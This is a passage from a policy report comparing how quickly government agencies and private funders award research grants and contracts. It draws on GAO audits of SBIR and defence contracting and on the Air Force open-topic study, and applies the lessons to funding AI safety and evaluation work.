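The Alignment Project's reliance on company money is more troubling. OpenAI provided £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon also contributed. The rules let each funder review and score applications by its own criteria. Developers have good reason to want alignment methods that work, so the conflict of interest is milder than if they were choosing tests of their own products. But they could still prefer methods that fit how they already train models. UK AISI could reduce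 this risk by publishing which funder paid for which project and how much say it had.

Teams with systemic grants had to release any software under an open-source licence and make reasonable efforts to publish their findings. In the Alignment Project, restrictions on publication depend on the project and the funder.

### What the projects have produced

UK AISI does not seem to have published an evaluation of any of the three programmes. The systemic grants had a 12-month term, so most of those projects should have finished by spring 2026. The projects included one at Oxford on evaluating and certifying AI agents that operate computers, and one at Nottingham on how to investigate AI safety incidents.

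The institute's main success criteria for these grants were finding promising topics for larger awards and building a shared understanding of the field. Those are reasonable aims for exploratory research, but the programme could meet both even if many individual findings were wrong. UK AISI would need experts to judge the quality of the finished work. It could also follow the 62 shortlisted teams that did not win, to see how many did the research anyway.

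It is too early to judge the Alignment Project's longer grants fairly. The project's announcement describes plans, including one from LawZero, a nonprofit building an AI system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. LawZero's founder, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, sits on the project's advisory board. The board may not have been involved in the selection, and UK AISI told applicants that it would consider conflicts of interest. But UK AISI should have explained how it handled this one when it announced the grant.

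Every Alignment Project team must submit a final report on its findings. Teams whose four-to-six-month projects began in February should have submitted theirs by now, and UK AISI could publish those reports.

### How quickly private funders answer

Private funders face fewer rules, so their response times give some idea of how quickly a government fund could respond. Open Philanthropy, a large American funder of AI safety work, ran a rolling call on AI governance that also covered model evaluations. Applicants started with a form that should take no more than an hour. According to its *Request for proposals*, Open Philanthropy aimed to reply within three weeks, and to most applicants within one. Promising applicants then spent two to six hours on a full proposal and waited up to three more weeks.

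A positive second reply at the end of those six weeks meant only that Open Philanthropy would start investigating the proposal, and it gave no time limit for the investigation. Under the Challenge Fund's revised timetable, applicants would get a funding decision in about ten weeks, including time to improve the proposal. Going by these stated timetables, UK AISI may have been about as fast. Open Philanthropy's main advantages were that it asked for much less writing and planned to keep its call open indefinitely.

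Even so, it ran short of staff. In October 2024, it reported that it was receiving more applications than it could handle and would reject some proposals it would previously have taken further. A government fund could protect its response times in the same way, but they would look good partly because it was turning away worthwhile projects.

The AI company Thinking Machines promised in *Safety Research Grants* to review proposals within a week of a single September deadline. Applicants needed to submit only a one-page summary, CVs and some administrative details. A week is plausible for material that short, although the promise covered only the review, not the signing of a grant agreement.

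Private funding can also be slow. The AI Safety Fund, financed by leading AI developers and several philanthropists, announced 11 grantees in December 2025, about a year after its calls for proposals. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, the organisation managing the fund said in June 2025 that it was closing, so the Forum, an industry body, had to take over. The change probably caused some of the delay.

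## Audits and award records on speed

Most timetables for fast programmes are plans or promises. The fullest record of how long US research awards actually take comes from two programmes for small firms. Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR) reserves part of federal agencies' research money for these firms, and a smaller programme funds those that team up with a university or another nonprofit research institution. Eleven agencies made 6,307 awards worth about $4.5 billion through the two programmes in fiscal year 2023, according to GAO's *Small Business Research Programs* (2025). The agencies used contracts, grants, cooperative agreements and, in a few cases, other transaction (OT) agreements.

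### The 90-day and 180-day standards

SBIR deadlines normally run from the day a call closes. Most agencies must notify the winners within 90 days and should sign the awards within 180. The National Science Foundation (NSF) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, have a year to notify winners and 15 months to sign awards. Both agencies use outside reviewers.

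GAO's *Small Business Research Programs* (2022) found that from fiscal year 2016 to 2021, defence agencies signed 65% of their awards on time, and civilian agencies other than NSF and NIH signed 85%. The number of awards grew by 39% over those years, but the median time from closing date to signature across all the agencies fell from 178 days to 151, and the mean from 200 to 182.

On-time rates can exaggerate small differences. NIST, which houses the AI testing center CAISI, notified 99% of its winners on time from 2016 to 2020. In 2021 the rate fell by 65 percentage points, but the median notice went out after 91 days, one day late. NIST signed its awards faster than all but two of the other 28 agencies and sub-agencies in the audit, although it made only 17 awards.

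GAO also published average times for each agency, and the table shows a selection for fiscal year 2021, in days. Subtracting the time to notice from the time to signature gives the time each agency spent on an award after telling the winner.

| Agency | Awards | Closing date to notice | Notice to signature | Closing date to signature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Special Operations Command | 51 | 45 | 39 | 84 |
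| NIST | 17 | 90 | 17 | 107 |
| NASA | 525 | 77 | 55 | 132 |
| Air Force | 1,729 | 101 | 41 | 142 |
| DARPA | 113 | 35 | 133 | 168 |
| NSF | 496 | 236 | 0 | 236 |
| NIH | 1,225 | 188 | 76 | 264 |
| Army (SBIR only) | 345 | 69 | 205 | 274 |

DARPA took five weeks to choose its winners and then more than four months to sign awards with them. Halving the time before it notified winners would have saved about 17 days, while halving the time afterward would have saved 66. The Army took 274 days, three-quarters of them after it had notified the winners. At agencies like these, a lighter scientific review would risk quality and save little time.

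NSF is different because it notifies winners and signs awards at about the same time, so its figures do not show how long review alone took. The figures also cover only its small-business awards. For ordinary NSF grants, the commonly cited six-month figure is a goal for answering applicants. The GAO audits do not measure how long RAPID or EAGER grants take.

### Open and conventional topics

An SBIR call can contain open or conventional topics. An open topic lets a firm propose both the need and the solution, much as a broad agency announcement (BAA) lets researchers propose the project. In a conventional topic, the agency specifies the need. Three departments used both kinds in fiscal year 2023. The table shows the share of awards they signed within the recommended time after the closing date. The recommended time was 180 days at the defence and energy departments and 15 months at NIH, which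 made more than 95% of the health department's awards.

| | Open topics | Conventional topics |
|---|---|---|
| Department of Defense | 94% | 61% |
| Air Force alone | 98% | 36% |
| Department of Health and Human Services | 86% | 81% |
| Department of Energy | 100% | 96% |

The Air Force made more than half of the defence department's awards, so it accounts for much of the department's gap. Officials told GAO that the gap was due to staffing. AFWERX, the Air Force's innovation office, handles the open-topic awards and sets aside periods when its contracting staff work only on them. The offices that sponsor conventional topics issue their own awards.

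This explanation is more convincing than the idea that open topics are inherently faster. NASA used only conventional topics and signed 98% of its 455 awards on time. One might expect open topics to take longer, since they attract more proposals per topic and more first-time applicants. In 2023 the defence department received 8,281 proposals for its open topics, more than for its conventional ones, though it had published about 12 times as many conventional topics.

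The awards also differed in other ways. When the Air Force introduced open topics, it cut the maximum first-stage award from $276,000 to $50,000, and smaller awards are presumably easier to negotiate. One agency component made all its open-topic awards as grants and all its conventional ones as contracts, so the effect of topic type can't be separated from that of legal form in its figures. The labels are also unreliable, because at three agencies more than a third of the calls labelled conventional were as broad as other agencies' open ones.

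GAO found no consistent difference in speed between open and conventional topics. The Department of Energy notified winners on time less often for open topics (53%) than for conventional ones (66%), but the difference was not statistically significant. Across all 11 agencies, officials notified winners on time more often for conventional topics but signed awards on time more often for open ones. A fund that set its own research questions would not necessarily make awards more slowly, especially if it had its own contracting staff.

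### Why 31 days is the wrong figure for research contracts

Ordinary defence contracts at first seem much faster. The Congressional Research Service report on noncompetitive contracts gives an average lead time of 31 days for competitive defence contracts and 322 days for high-value ones. These figures come from GAO's *Defense Contracts* (2024), which measured the time from solicitation to contract signing for awards above $250,000.

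Both figures are medians. The 31 days covers only competed awards in fiscal year 2022. The 322 days covers 247 stand-alone contracts, competed or not, of $250 million or more from 2019 to 2022.

The larger problem is that most of the awards were unlike a new research contract. About 78% were orders under existing contracts, with a median of 21 days. Orders from the Defense Logistics Agency, which buys supplies for the armed forces, made up nearly a quarter of all the awards and were often placed with the help of automation. Almost 90% of those orders had the same solicitation and signature date. A median across all the awards therefore mostly reflects how fast the department can reorder things it already buys.

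Several other medians from the same audit are more useful for someone planning AI safety research:

| Defence awards, fiscal years 2019 to 2022 | Median days from solicitation to signature |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone contracts of $250,000 to $10 million | 90 |
| All research and development contracts and orders | 137 |
| Navy research and development | 102 |
| Air Force research and development | 131 |
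| Army research and development | 247 |

The 137-day figure is the closest to a measured time for BAAs, but it also includes research bought in other ways, and the data do not separate the two. Even with separate data, a BAA that stays open all year would be hard to time. If an official entered the date the BAA opened as the start date, a proposal that arrived in the seventh month and led to a contract two months later would count as a nine-month award.

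The Army took more than twice as long as the Navy, although both follow the same federal and defence purchasing rules. They may buy different kinds of research, but the gap suggests that an agency's choice of projects and its management can affect speed as much as the legal instrument does.

The type of payment may also affect how long an award takes. Stand-alone contracts that reimbursed costs took a median of 209 days, compared with 77 for fixed-price ones, partly because many fixed-price contracts are for commercial products bought under simplified procedures. The pattern is similar in SBIR, where agencies signed fewer than half of their cost-reimbursement contracts on time. Reimbursing costs protects a small research team from overruns, but the team may wait longer for a signature.

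Before the department adopted a common definition of lead time in 2018, its figures were even harder to compare. GAO found that year that the Air Force measured lead time from when it issued the solicitation, while the other components used different starting points. GAO's own calculations for 129 weapons-related contracts showed lead times from less than a month to more than four years.

### Other transactions and the Defense Innovation Unit

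The time an OT takes varies widely. In its 2025 study of 18 weapon programmes, GAO heard of OT lead times from about one month to 16 months. An earlier sample of 11 prototype OTs took between 45 and 370 days. Even the OTs for COVID-19 vaccines, despite their urgency, took from 27 days to eight months.

These samples are small and do not represent OTs in general, so an agency cannot use them to calculate a typical wait. They do show that an OT can be very slow, since sixteen months is longer than the 423 days in the 2026 MURI plan.

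Officials in most of the weapon programmes still believed that OTs had saved time:

- One team heard proposals in person instead of reading them, and estimated that this saved more than three months.
- Army officials said that internal approvals took at least two months less than for a standard contract.
- Another official put the time from solicitation to receiving proposals at one to two months for an OT and three to six for a contract.

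Nobody ran the same programme both ways, so these savings are estimates. Some also came from choices an agency could make under a standard contract. For example, the White House budget office, OMB, recommends oral presentations for ordinary purchases. The defence department's guide calls it a "myth" that OTs are always faster, partly because an agency may keep its slow approval process.

The Defense Innovation Unit reports that it took a mean of 197 days to award a prototype OT agreement in fiscal year 2023 (Edwards, 2024, *Defense Innovation Unit Transitioned 10 Commercial Prototypes to DOD Users*). The 60 to 90 days that the unit advertises is a best case, and a company that planned around 90 days would have waited an average of 107 days longer than expected.

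Edwards does not specify when the 197 days began. If the unit counted from the day it posted the call, the figure covers nearly the whole wait. If it started counting later, the wait was longer than 197 days. The SBIR median of 151 days runs from the closing date, so it excludes the time the call was open. If the call had been open for 45 days, the SBIR median would be 196 days from the opening, close to the unit's 197.

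The unit is probably faster than it would be if it wrote a full specification for every purchase. But its average was longer than the 137-day median for defence research contracts and orders. Part of the gap comes from comparing a mean with a median, since a few very slow awards raise a mean much more. Even so, the public figures do not show that the unit, the best-known user of fast agreements, is faster than ordinary research contracting.

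### Where the time goes

Two civilian agencies became much faster largely by reorganising their work. The Environmental Protection Agency signed no more than 30% of its SBIR awards on time in any year from 2016 to 2020. It then began running its outside and internal reviews at the same time and adopted a new electronic review system. In 2023 it signed all of its awards on time. The Department of Agriculture had never exceeded 38%, but reached 86% in 2021 after it sent staff more reminders and began issuing awards throughout the year instead of all at once.

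By contrast, NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency, became slower after it switched from contracts to grants in 2019. Its notices to winners fell well behind schedule, which officials blamed on a growing number of applications and inconsistent answers from applicants. Agency staff and applicants both have to learn a new legal instrument, so the agency may lose time before it saves any.

Shortages of contracting staff are a common cause of delay. GAO's *Small Business Research Programs* (2020) identified dedicated contracting officers as a way to speed up awards, and the later Air Force figures support this. In 2022 the Army began a pilot to assign dedicated staff to about 80% of its SBIR awards. Officials from one defence component told GAO that it had turned down requests for production OTs because it lacked experienced staff. Others warned that the shortage could worsen if the department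 cut its acquisition workforce. Losing such staff may slow OTs, an agency's most flexible instrument, before it slows other awards.

Applicants cause delays too. Some small firms have nobody on site who can sign a contract, which can add between a day and several weeks. Others are slow to register or to agree on rates with the agency. A small AI safety group with one part-time administrator would probably have the same trouble.

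Security checks are a newer source of delay. The Department of Energy notified 99% of its conventional-topic winners on time in 2022 but only 66% in 2023, and for open topics the rate fell from 86% to 53%. Officials at the Small Business Administration, which oversees SBIR, said new checks for foreign risks were partly responsible. The department still signed nearly all of its 2023 awards within 180 days, so it apparently made up the time later.

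Late budgets can delay an award that is otherwise ready. When Congress has no budget in place by the start of the fiscal year, it usually passes a continuing resolution, a temporary law that keeps agencies running at roughly their previous level of spending. The defence department worked under one for part of the year in five of the six years from 2016. In 2021 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images for the military, could not issue awards until mid-May, and blamed the late budget for 11 awards that missed the 180-day limit.

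Some slow awards save time later. ARPA-E, the energy department's advanced research agency, negotiates one agreement of around $2 million that covers every phase of an SBIR project. The agency took 216 days on average to sign these agreements in 2021, but teams do not have to wait for a new one between phases. For a two-year AI safety project, that could be better than a 90-day award followed by another application halfway through.

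### The SBIR lapse of 2025 and 2026

The law that authorises SBIR expired on 30 September 2025, and Congress did not renew it until April 2026. For more than six months, agencies could not make new SBIR awards, whether through grants, contracts or OTs. The gap was longer than the 180 days in which most agencies were supposed to close a call, choose the winners and sign the awards.

A firm that applied to a call closing on 1 July 2025 should have had a signed award by 28 December. If the agency had not signed by the end of September, the firm would have waited until April 2026, at least 274 days after the closing date. Dedicated staff and a model agreement would have helped only if the agency had signed within the first three months.

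The uncertainty was already delaying other work before the programme lapsed. The defence department had agreed to write clearer guidance on open topics, but by January 2025 it planned to take until June 2026 so that it could include any changes Congress made when renewing the law.

Agencies with other money and legal powers could still fund small firms during the lapse, for instance through a BAA, which does not depend on the SBIR law. But a firm that had written its proposal for SBIR would have had to find a suitable call and probably start again.

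### Political review of grants

Grants now need an additional approval. Executive Order 14332, which President Trump signed on 7 August 2025, required each agency to have a senior political appointee set up a process for reviewing new calls for grants and the awards. Appointees must use their own judgement rather than routinely defer to other people's recommendations. Until an agency had set up the process, it could not issue a new call without the appointee's approval, unless the law required the call.

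Under the order, a rolling call for grants needs approval when it opens, and each award may need it too. An appointee who reviewed awards weekly would add little delay, but one who waited for a large batch could undo much of the benefit of accepting proposals all year. The order does not cover procurement contracts, so a contract under a BAA may now have an advantage over a grant under the same announcement.

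It is unclear how much time the new review has added. GAO's latest SBIR award times are from fiscal year 2023, two years before the order. Later SBIR records will also be hard to interpret, because the programme lapsed 55 days after the order and either event could have caused a slow award from that period. A better test would be to compare grants and contracts for similar research at an agency that kept funding both.

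The order also told OMB to revise the government's general rules on grants. OMB proposed a rule in 2026, which PubKGroup's *Reforming the Federal Contracts and Grants System* lists under the headline "Federal Grants Overhauled". A proposed rule does not bind agencies, so it could have delayed awards only indirectly, for example if an agency postponed a call for proposals because the terms might soon change.

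### What the records leave out

GAO's SBIR audits measure timing only for awards that agencies made. They do not show how long rejected applicants waited for an answer, or how many selected firms gave up before signing. If slow negotiations drive away the firms with the least money, the average time to award can fall because the slowest cases are no longer counted.

Figures on late awards leave out awards that were never issued. While the Air Force was changing its SBIR programme, it failed to issue some awards that firms were expecting. It later found money for some of these "legacy" awards and signed them in 2020 and 2021, long after their calls had closed. These awards lowered its on-time rate for 2021, but the delays had not shown up in the figures before then. The SBIR lapse may distort the records in the same way. If an agency cancelled a call in the autumn of 2025 and issued a new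 one after April, the count of days would restart, and a firm that had waited a year could be recorded as receiving its award in 150 days.

The records also leave out time at both ends of the process. The SBIR figures exclude the time the agency spent writing the call and the weeks firms spent writing proposals. The defence contract data start earlier, with the solicitation, but still omit the planning before it. Neither includes the wait between signature and first payment.

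GAO confirmed that since 2023 the public SBIR database has contained the dates needed to calculate how long each award took, including the closing date and the date of notice. Outsiders could use these dates to compare the speed of AI testing awards with that of other awards, without waiting for the official annual reports, which have often been more than a year late.

Even a complete set of dates would not show all the harm from delay. Two firms told GAO that an agency had signed their awards late without moving the start date of the work, so they had less time to do the same research. One thought the quality of its research had probably suffered.

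## Natural experiments on open and specified calls

Award dates show how fast an agency signs agreements, but they don't measure the effect of its funding. The best evidence on that effect comes from the US Air Force, which in 2018 began running open topics in its SBIR programme alongside conventional ones. *Opening Up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2025) compared firms that narrowly won with firms that narrowly lost in each kind of competition. Winning an open award made firms more likely to sell to the military, raise venture capital and patent inventions. Winning a conventional award had none of these benefits but made firms more likely to win further SBIR awards.

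### Two kinds of competition, one way of choosing winners

Conventional topics specified what was needed, such as a replacement for the silver paint on advanced aircraft, while under an open topic firms chose which technology to propose. Each call for proposals contained many conventional topics but only one open topic, so the two kinds of competition differed greatly in size.

| | Conventional | Open |
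|---|---|---|
| First-stage award | About $150,000 | About $50,000 |
| Length of first stage | 9 months | 3 months |
| Topics in the main sample | 328 | 6 |
| Average proposals per topic | 14 | 275 |
| Proposals per winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

The Air Force chose winners the same way for open and specified calls. Government evaluators independently scored each proposal on its technology, team and commercial potential. The Air Force then added up the scores and funded the highest-scoring firms until the topic's money ran out.

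Howell and colleagues obtained the scores of both winners and losers, which the Air Force never publishes. The full data cover 21,365 proposals from 6,701 firms between 2003 and 2019, with gaps because some years' records were accidentally destroyed. The main sample has 2,283 firms that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won an SBIR award. The researchers followed all of them until January 2023.

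### Comparing firms on either side of the line

A simple comparison of winners and losers would make almost any programme look good, because evaluators try to pick the better firms. A regression discontinuity design avoids this problem by comparing only firms close to the award line. Suppose a topic has money for three awards, and the firms in third and fourth place score 81 and 80. A one-point difference is mostly luck, so the two firms should have similar prospects. If third-placed firms later do much better than fourth-placed ones across hundreds of topics, the award is the likely cause.

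The method fails if officials can push a favoured firm over the cutoff. Howell and colleagues found no unusual cluster of firms just above it. They also compared firms just above and below it on 11 characteristics, such as age, size and earlier patents, separately for open and conventional topics. Only one of the 22 comparisons showed a significant difference, about what chance would produce. Among conventional applicants, the winners had more earlier venture capital. That advantage cannot explain why conventional awards did so badly.

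In simplified form, their model is:

later outcome = a × (won an award) + b × (won an open award) + adjustments for rank, score and topic

An open award raised a firm's chance of getting a later defence contract by 11.4 percentage points, while a conventional award lowered it by 8.6 points, a difference of 20.0 points.

### What the awards changed

The table shows the main results in percentage points. The contracts exclude SBIR awards and anything worth less than $50,000.

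| Outcome after the decision | Effect of a conventional award | Effect of an open award | Average among all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence contract | −8.6 | +11.4 | 16.6% |
| Venture capital | −0.6 | +11.8 | 9.2% |
| Any patent | −8.7 | +8.9 | 11.2% |
| Highly original patent | −1.4 | +7.0 | 3.6% |
| More than one further SBIR award | +9.3 | −0.7 | 3.1% |

A patent counts as highly original if it draws on an unusually wide range of earlier technologies. The paper reports a venture capital effect of 178% of the average, but its table implies about 128%, which is still very large for a $50,000 award.

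The gap between open and conventional awards was statistically significant for each of the first four outcomes, but its size is much less certain. For defence contracts, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 to 39 percentage points. Much of the estimated gap also comes from the negative figure for conventional awards, which could easily be due to chance.

The Small Business Technology Council, a trade group that defends conventional topics, objected to an early draft of the study. It complained, among other things, that the draft's tables showed conventional firms winning more than twice as many later defence contracts (SBTC, 2022). In that draft, 32.4% of conventional applicants and 14.8% of open applicants later got a defence contract. But those averages include applicants that didn't win an award. Conventional topics attracted firms that were already good at selling to the military,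 and those that narrowly missed an award did about as well as those that narrowly won.

SBTC also argued that awards from 2017 to 2019 had not had time to produce results. This is a reasonable concern about slow military technology, but the data on older awards largely resolve it. Howell and colleagues also found no positive effect on contracts, venture capital or patents for conventional awards made between 2003 and 2016, which had at least six years to show one. This finding also makes it unlikely that open topics had simply drawn the best projects away from conventional ones.

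### Lock-in

A conventional award increased only a firm's chance of winning more SBIR awards, an effect Howell and colleagues call "lock-in". Winners and losers near the award line start out much alike, so the winners' later awards cannot simply reflect greater ability. A first award may give a firm a reputation, contacts, or staff who know how to write proposals.

In the main sample, the 9.3-point effect was about three times the average but only weakly significant. The evidence is stronger for the 14,743 conventional proposals between 2003 and 2016, where winning raised the likelihood of further awards by 5.7 percentage points, from an average of 24%. That increase is very unlikely to be due to chance.

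It is too early to say that open topics avoid lock-in. Nearly all open-topic applicants in 2020 had won no Air Force SBIR award in the previous three years, compared with about 60% of conventional-topic applicants in 2019. But open topics had existed for only two years and were growing quickly, so most of their applicants would have been new even if open topics did lead to lock-in.

Congress has since tried to limit repeat winners in another way. The April 2026 law that renewed SBIR requires agencies to cap how many proposals a firm can submit, starting in fiscal year 2027 (Crowell & Moring, *SBIR/STTR Programs Reauthorized After Six-Month Lapse*, 2026). The caps will restrain firms that submit many proposals, but they will do less to limit repeat winners on narrow topics that only a few experienced firms can answer.

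### Did open topics just attract better firms?

Applicants to open topics were more likely than conventional applicants to come from San Francisco, Boston or New York, and 9.7% had already raised venture capital, compared with 2.3% of conventional applicants. If open awards worked only because they reached start-ups, an agency could get the same benefit by advertising its narrow topics to start-ups. Howell and colleagues tested this explanation in three ways.

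**Firm characteristics.** They first adjusted for each firm's age, number of employees and field of technology, using software to sort the proposals into 25 fields. The open advantage in defence contracts fell only from 20.0 points to 18.6. It was also larger among older firms and firms with more employees, the opposite of what one would expect if start-ups explained it. The type of applicant does matter for venture capital, where the open advantage was 22 points among younger firms and almost zero among older ones.

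SBTC had suspected that earlier venture capital explained the whole result, since investors often back the same firm again. The final version adjusts for this, and the advantage of open calls remains.

**Broad and narrow conventional topics.** The second test compared only conventional topics. The researchers measured a topic's breadth by how much the text of the proposals answering it varied. One of the broadest topics asked for a wearable device to detect chemical hazards, and one of the narrowest for a change to a model of landing-gear fatigue. Winning an award in the broadest third of topics raised the chance of a patent by 7.4 percentage points more than winning in the others, or 5.8 points after adjustments. The difference for defence contracts was not significant after the same adjustments, and there was almost no difference for venture capital. This test therefore supports openness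 only for patents. The Air Force also chose which topics to make broad, and may have chosen ones in fields where patents are easier to get.

The third test used 507 firms that had applied to conventional topics before 2018 and later applied to an open one. They were 16 years old on average, and more than half had already held a defence contract. Winning an open award still raised their chance of a later contract by about 15 percentage points and of a highly original patent by about 11. The effect on venture capital was not significant after adjustments. This is the most convincing of the three tests because open topics did not bring these firms to the Air Force for the first time.

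Together the tests make it likely that openness itself helps with contracts and patents, but the evidence is weaker for venture capital. Howell and colleagues also calculated that, on the most pessimistic assumptions, hidden differences between firms would explain about half of the advantage of open calls in contracts and venture capital.

Their explanation is that firms know of useful technologies that the Air Force has not thought to ask for. An open award lets a firm show that such a technology has a military use, and the prospect of large contracts then persuades investors to fund more development. Their example is Anduril, which received its first federal contract through an open award in 2019 and had won at least $756 million in defence contracts by the end of 2023. But Anduril already had venture capital, and nobody can tell what it would have done without the award.

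### Award size and stage

Open awards were a third the size of conventional ones, so more money cannot explain why they did better. In one round, the Air Force raised the open award from $50,000 to $75,000, and the researchers found no meaningful difference in the results.

An earlier study, Howell's *Financing Innovation* (2017), applied the same method to SBIR grants from another agency, the Department of Energy. A small first-stage grant roughly doubled a firm's chance of raising venture capital. It also increased patenting and revenue, and helped most when a firm was short of money. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, put the gain in venture capital at nine percentage points and the increase in patents, weighted by citations from later patents, at 30% or more.

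The second-stage grants achieved much less. They were worth $1 million each, compared with $150,000 for the first stage, according to slides published by the National Academies. Yet Howell writes in NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy* that they had no measurable effect beyond a small increase in patents. Almost 40% of first-stage winners did not apply for a second-stage grant. The later Air Force paper says this was partly because successful firms tended to turn to private investors instead. That paper also found no effect from second-stage conventional awards, although the sample was small.

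Large awards are not necessarily wasteful. The first-stage award may be so valuable partly because investors know that a second could follow. A nonprofit that tests AI models also cannot turn to venture capitalists after a successful pilot, so perhaps nobody will pay for the full project if the government does not.

The energy study also helps explain why conventional Air Force awards did so badly. The energy department's topics were much broader, with titles such as "Advanced Subsurface Energy Technologies". About half of its first-stage money in 2019 went to firms that had won nothing from the department in the previous three years, compared with about a quarter at the defence department. An agency can apparently choose the subject and still get good results if it leaves firms plenty of room in how they approach it. The energy grants offered no prospect of a government purchase, so an award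 can help even when the agency is not a future customer.

### What the Air Force study cannot settle

The study compares open topics with conventional ones, not fast awards with slow ones, so its results may mix the effects of openness and speed. GAO found that by fiscal year 2023 the Air Force was signing open-topic awards on time far more often than conventional ones. If open awards were already quicker in 2018 and 2019, some of their benefit could have come from speed, and the published tests would not separate the two effects.

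A March 2023 draft by Howell and colleagues includes a comparison that comes closer. It examined Air Force Pitch Days, where firms presented ideas on specific topics to officials who chose winners on the spot and expected them to sign a contract at the event. The applicants resembled those for open topics, but the researchers found no effect on venture capital or the other main outcomes. Very fast signing did not visibly help when the topic was specific, though the samples were small enough that a real benefit could have gone undetected. The comparison is not among the three tests in the final version.

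There were also only six open topics, so something peculiar to those rounds, such as an unusually good year for defence start-ups, could have affected the result. The researchers ran an additional test designed for small samples, using only the two firms on each side of the line. The evidence for venture capital remained very strong, but the evidence for the advantage in defence contracts became borderline, with p-values of 0.07 before adjustments and 0.05 after.

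Open awards covered broader topics than conventional ones, but they also required firms to look for an Air Force partner that might buy their product, and later rounds offered extra public money to match private investment. Howell and colleagues found that open awards increased venture capital even without the matching money. They could not separate the effect of looking for a customer, which might by itself have led to later contracts, from the other effects of open awards.

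The outcomes are also a poor measure of research quality. A later defence contract counted as success even if it was for a different technology. SBTC objects that venture capital is not a goal of the programme and that patents can reveal useful technology to rival countries. It would rather count contracts that build directly on SBIR work. Counting those would measure military use better, but it would still reveal little about whether a firm's research was correct.

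The draft's cost-benefit estimate depends heavily on which outcomes count as benefits. Howell and colleagues calculated that an open competition with one winner was worth about $710,000 more to the Air Force than a conventional one. They counted each additional dollar of defence contracts and venture capital as a dollar of benefit, but a contract is also a cost to the government, and an investment may fail. The researchers called the estimate coarse, and it is safer to rely on the measured effects.

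Finally, one of the four researchers, Jason Rathje, worked for the Air Force, which had an interest in showing that its reform worked. The researchers have published their code, but the proposals and scores are confidential, so outsiders cannot fully check the results.

### What carries over to AI evaluation

SBIR pays small businesses, but much of the expertise in AI evaluation is in universities and nonprofits, which rarely seek venture capital and may publish a new test without patenting it. The sizes of the Air Force effects therefore cannot be used to predict what an AI fund would achieve.

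The reason openness helped may apply to some AI research. Microeconomic Insights' *How to get Better Innovation by Opening up R&D Procurement*, a summary by the same researchers, suggests that open calls suit technologies with separable parts, low barriers to entry and plenty of civilian innovation. Many AI tests fit that description, since a small team can write one and others can add it to their own collections. Tests that need access to unreleased models or very large amounts of computing power do not fit it.

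A government testing body will also sometimes know the need better than any applicant. CAISI and UK AISI have tested models before release, and their staff may know of a dangerous capability that they cannot measure well. An open call would be an indirect way to get a test for it, particularly if the details are secret. The Air Force itself planned to keep about 20% of its SBIR budget for conventional topics. AFWERX's *Specific Topic* describes the 2026 version of these topics as a defined problem with a known Air Force customer.

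Open calls make more sense for failures that nobody in government has thought of. An agency that asks only for better tests of whether a model can write malicious software will not hear from a researcher who has noticed that AI agents behave differently in groups. For most other work, the energy department's approach of naming the problem but leaving the method to applicants looks best. AI Forge's challenges already do roughly this. The lock-in finding is a reason not to make them much narrower, since the few teams that can answer a very specific call may become the only ones that ever apply.

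An AI fund could also borrow the requirement to look for a customer. It could ask applicants to an open call to name an agency, developer or research group that would use their test, and to say what decision the test would inform. This would discourage benchmarks that nobody needs, but it should not be compulsory for theoretical work.

A funder that keeps its proposal scores could eventually repeat the Air Force study with better measures of success, such as whether other researchers reproduce a team's findings or a testing body adopts its method. UK AISI's Alignment Project funded 60 of the 101 teams it shortlisted. If about half of such teams succeed, even comparing all the funded teams with all the unfunded ones would reliably detect only a difference of about 20 percentage points or more. Fewer teams would be near the funding cutoff, so a study of those teams would require the funder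 to score proposals the same way over several rounds.

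## Follow-up studies of awards made with light review

The Air Force study could not separate the effect of quick awards from that of open topics. Studies of programmes that deliberately cut back on review come closer to showing whether fast selection funds worse research. The two most relevant programmes are an NSF scheme in which staff approved small grants themselves and Fast Grants, a private fund that answered COVID-19 researchers within days. Both funded some excellent work, but neither evaluation compared the grants with similar ones chosen more slowly. None of these studies measures the quality of AI safety research funded this way, so they are only indirect evidence of how well a fast AI safety fund would work.

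### Small grants approved by NSF staff

From 1990 to 2006, NSF ran Small Grants for Exploratory Research (SGER), the forerunner of its RAPID and EAGER grants. A researcher usually discussed an idea with a programme officer and then sent a proposal of a few pages, which the officer could approve without outside review. NSF made 4,972 of these awards, worth $284 million, or about $57,000 each. In fiscal year 2005 it funded 76% of SGER proposals, more than three times the rate for reviewed proposals. The rate was higher because the early conversations had filtered out many unsuitable ideas.

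NSF hired SRI International, a nonprofit research company, to evaluate the scheme. *Evaluating transformative research programmes* (Wagner and Alexander, 2013) draws on interviews with 20 programme managers, a survey of more than 4,000 grantees, 80% of whom replied, and an analysis of citations. Wagner and Alexander concluded that more than 10% of the awards had led to "transformative" results, such as new fields of research. They had expected about 1%. One award supported early work on reading DNA with a tiny pore, before anyone had proposed the idea in a refereed journal.

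The 10% figure is hard to interpret. Wagner and Alexander found their candidates largely through grantees' survey answers and programme officers' comments, and did not assess ordinary NSF grants the same way. Recipients of ordinary grants might also have called their work transformative. The evaluators acknowledge that they had no control group, but the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy organisation, cites their evaluation as having found SGER "wildly effective".

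Grantees' later proposals are better evidence. Two-thirds of those surveyed had used their first SGER results in a regular proposal or planned to. Among those known to have submitted one, 73% had won funding, 18% had been rejected and 9% were awaiting a decision. Outside experts review regular proposals, so people with no stake in the original decision endorsed much of this work. But the success rate overstates how well SGER projects did, since researchers whose projects had failed were less likely to apply.

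The evaluation also provides little evidence about urgent research, because Wagner and Alexander left urgent grants out of their analysis of transformative results. They report that NSF processed SGER awards much faster than reviewed ones, but they do not give the difference in days.

NSF's staff could commit up to 5% of the agency's funds to SGER, but a 2001 review found that they had committed only about 0.6%. Wagner and Alexander suspect that NSF did not reward its officers for taking risks. If an agency lets its staff approve AI safety grants alone, few may do so unless managers make clear that some failures are acceptable.

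### Fast Grants

Fast Grants opened in April 2020. Its founders describe it in *What We Learned Doing Fast Grants*, published by the venture capital firm a16z. They designed an application form that took less than half an hour to complete, and they gave out the first round of grants within 48 hours. Later rounds took up to two weeks because reviewers often had to examine earlier results. The founders cite 200 to 600 days for a decision from NIH.

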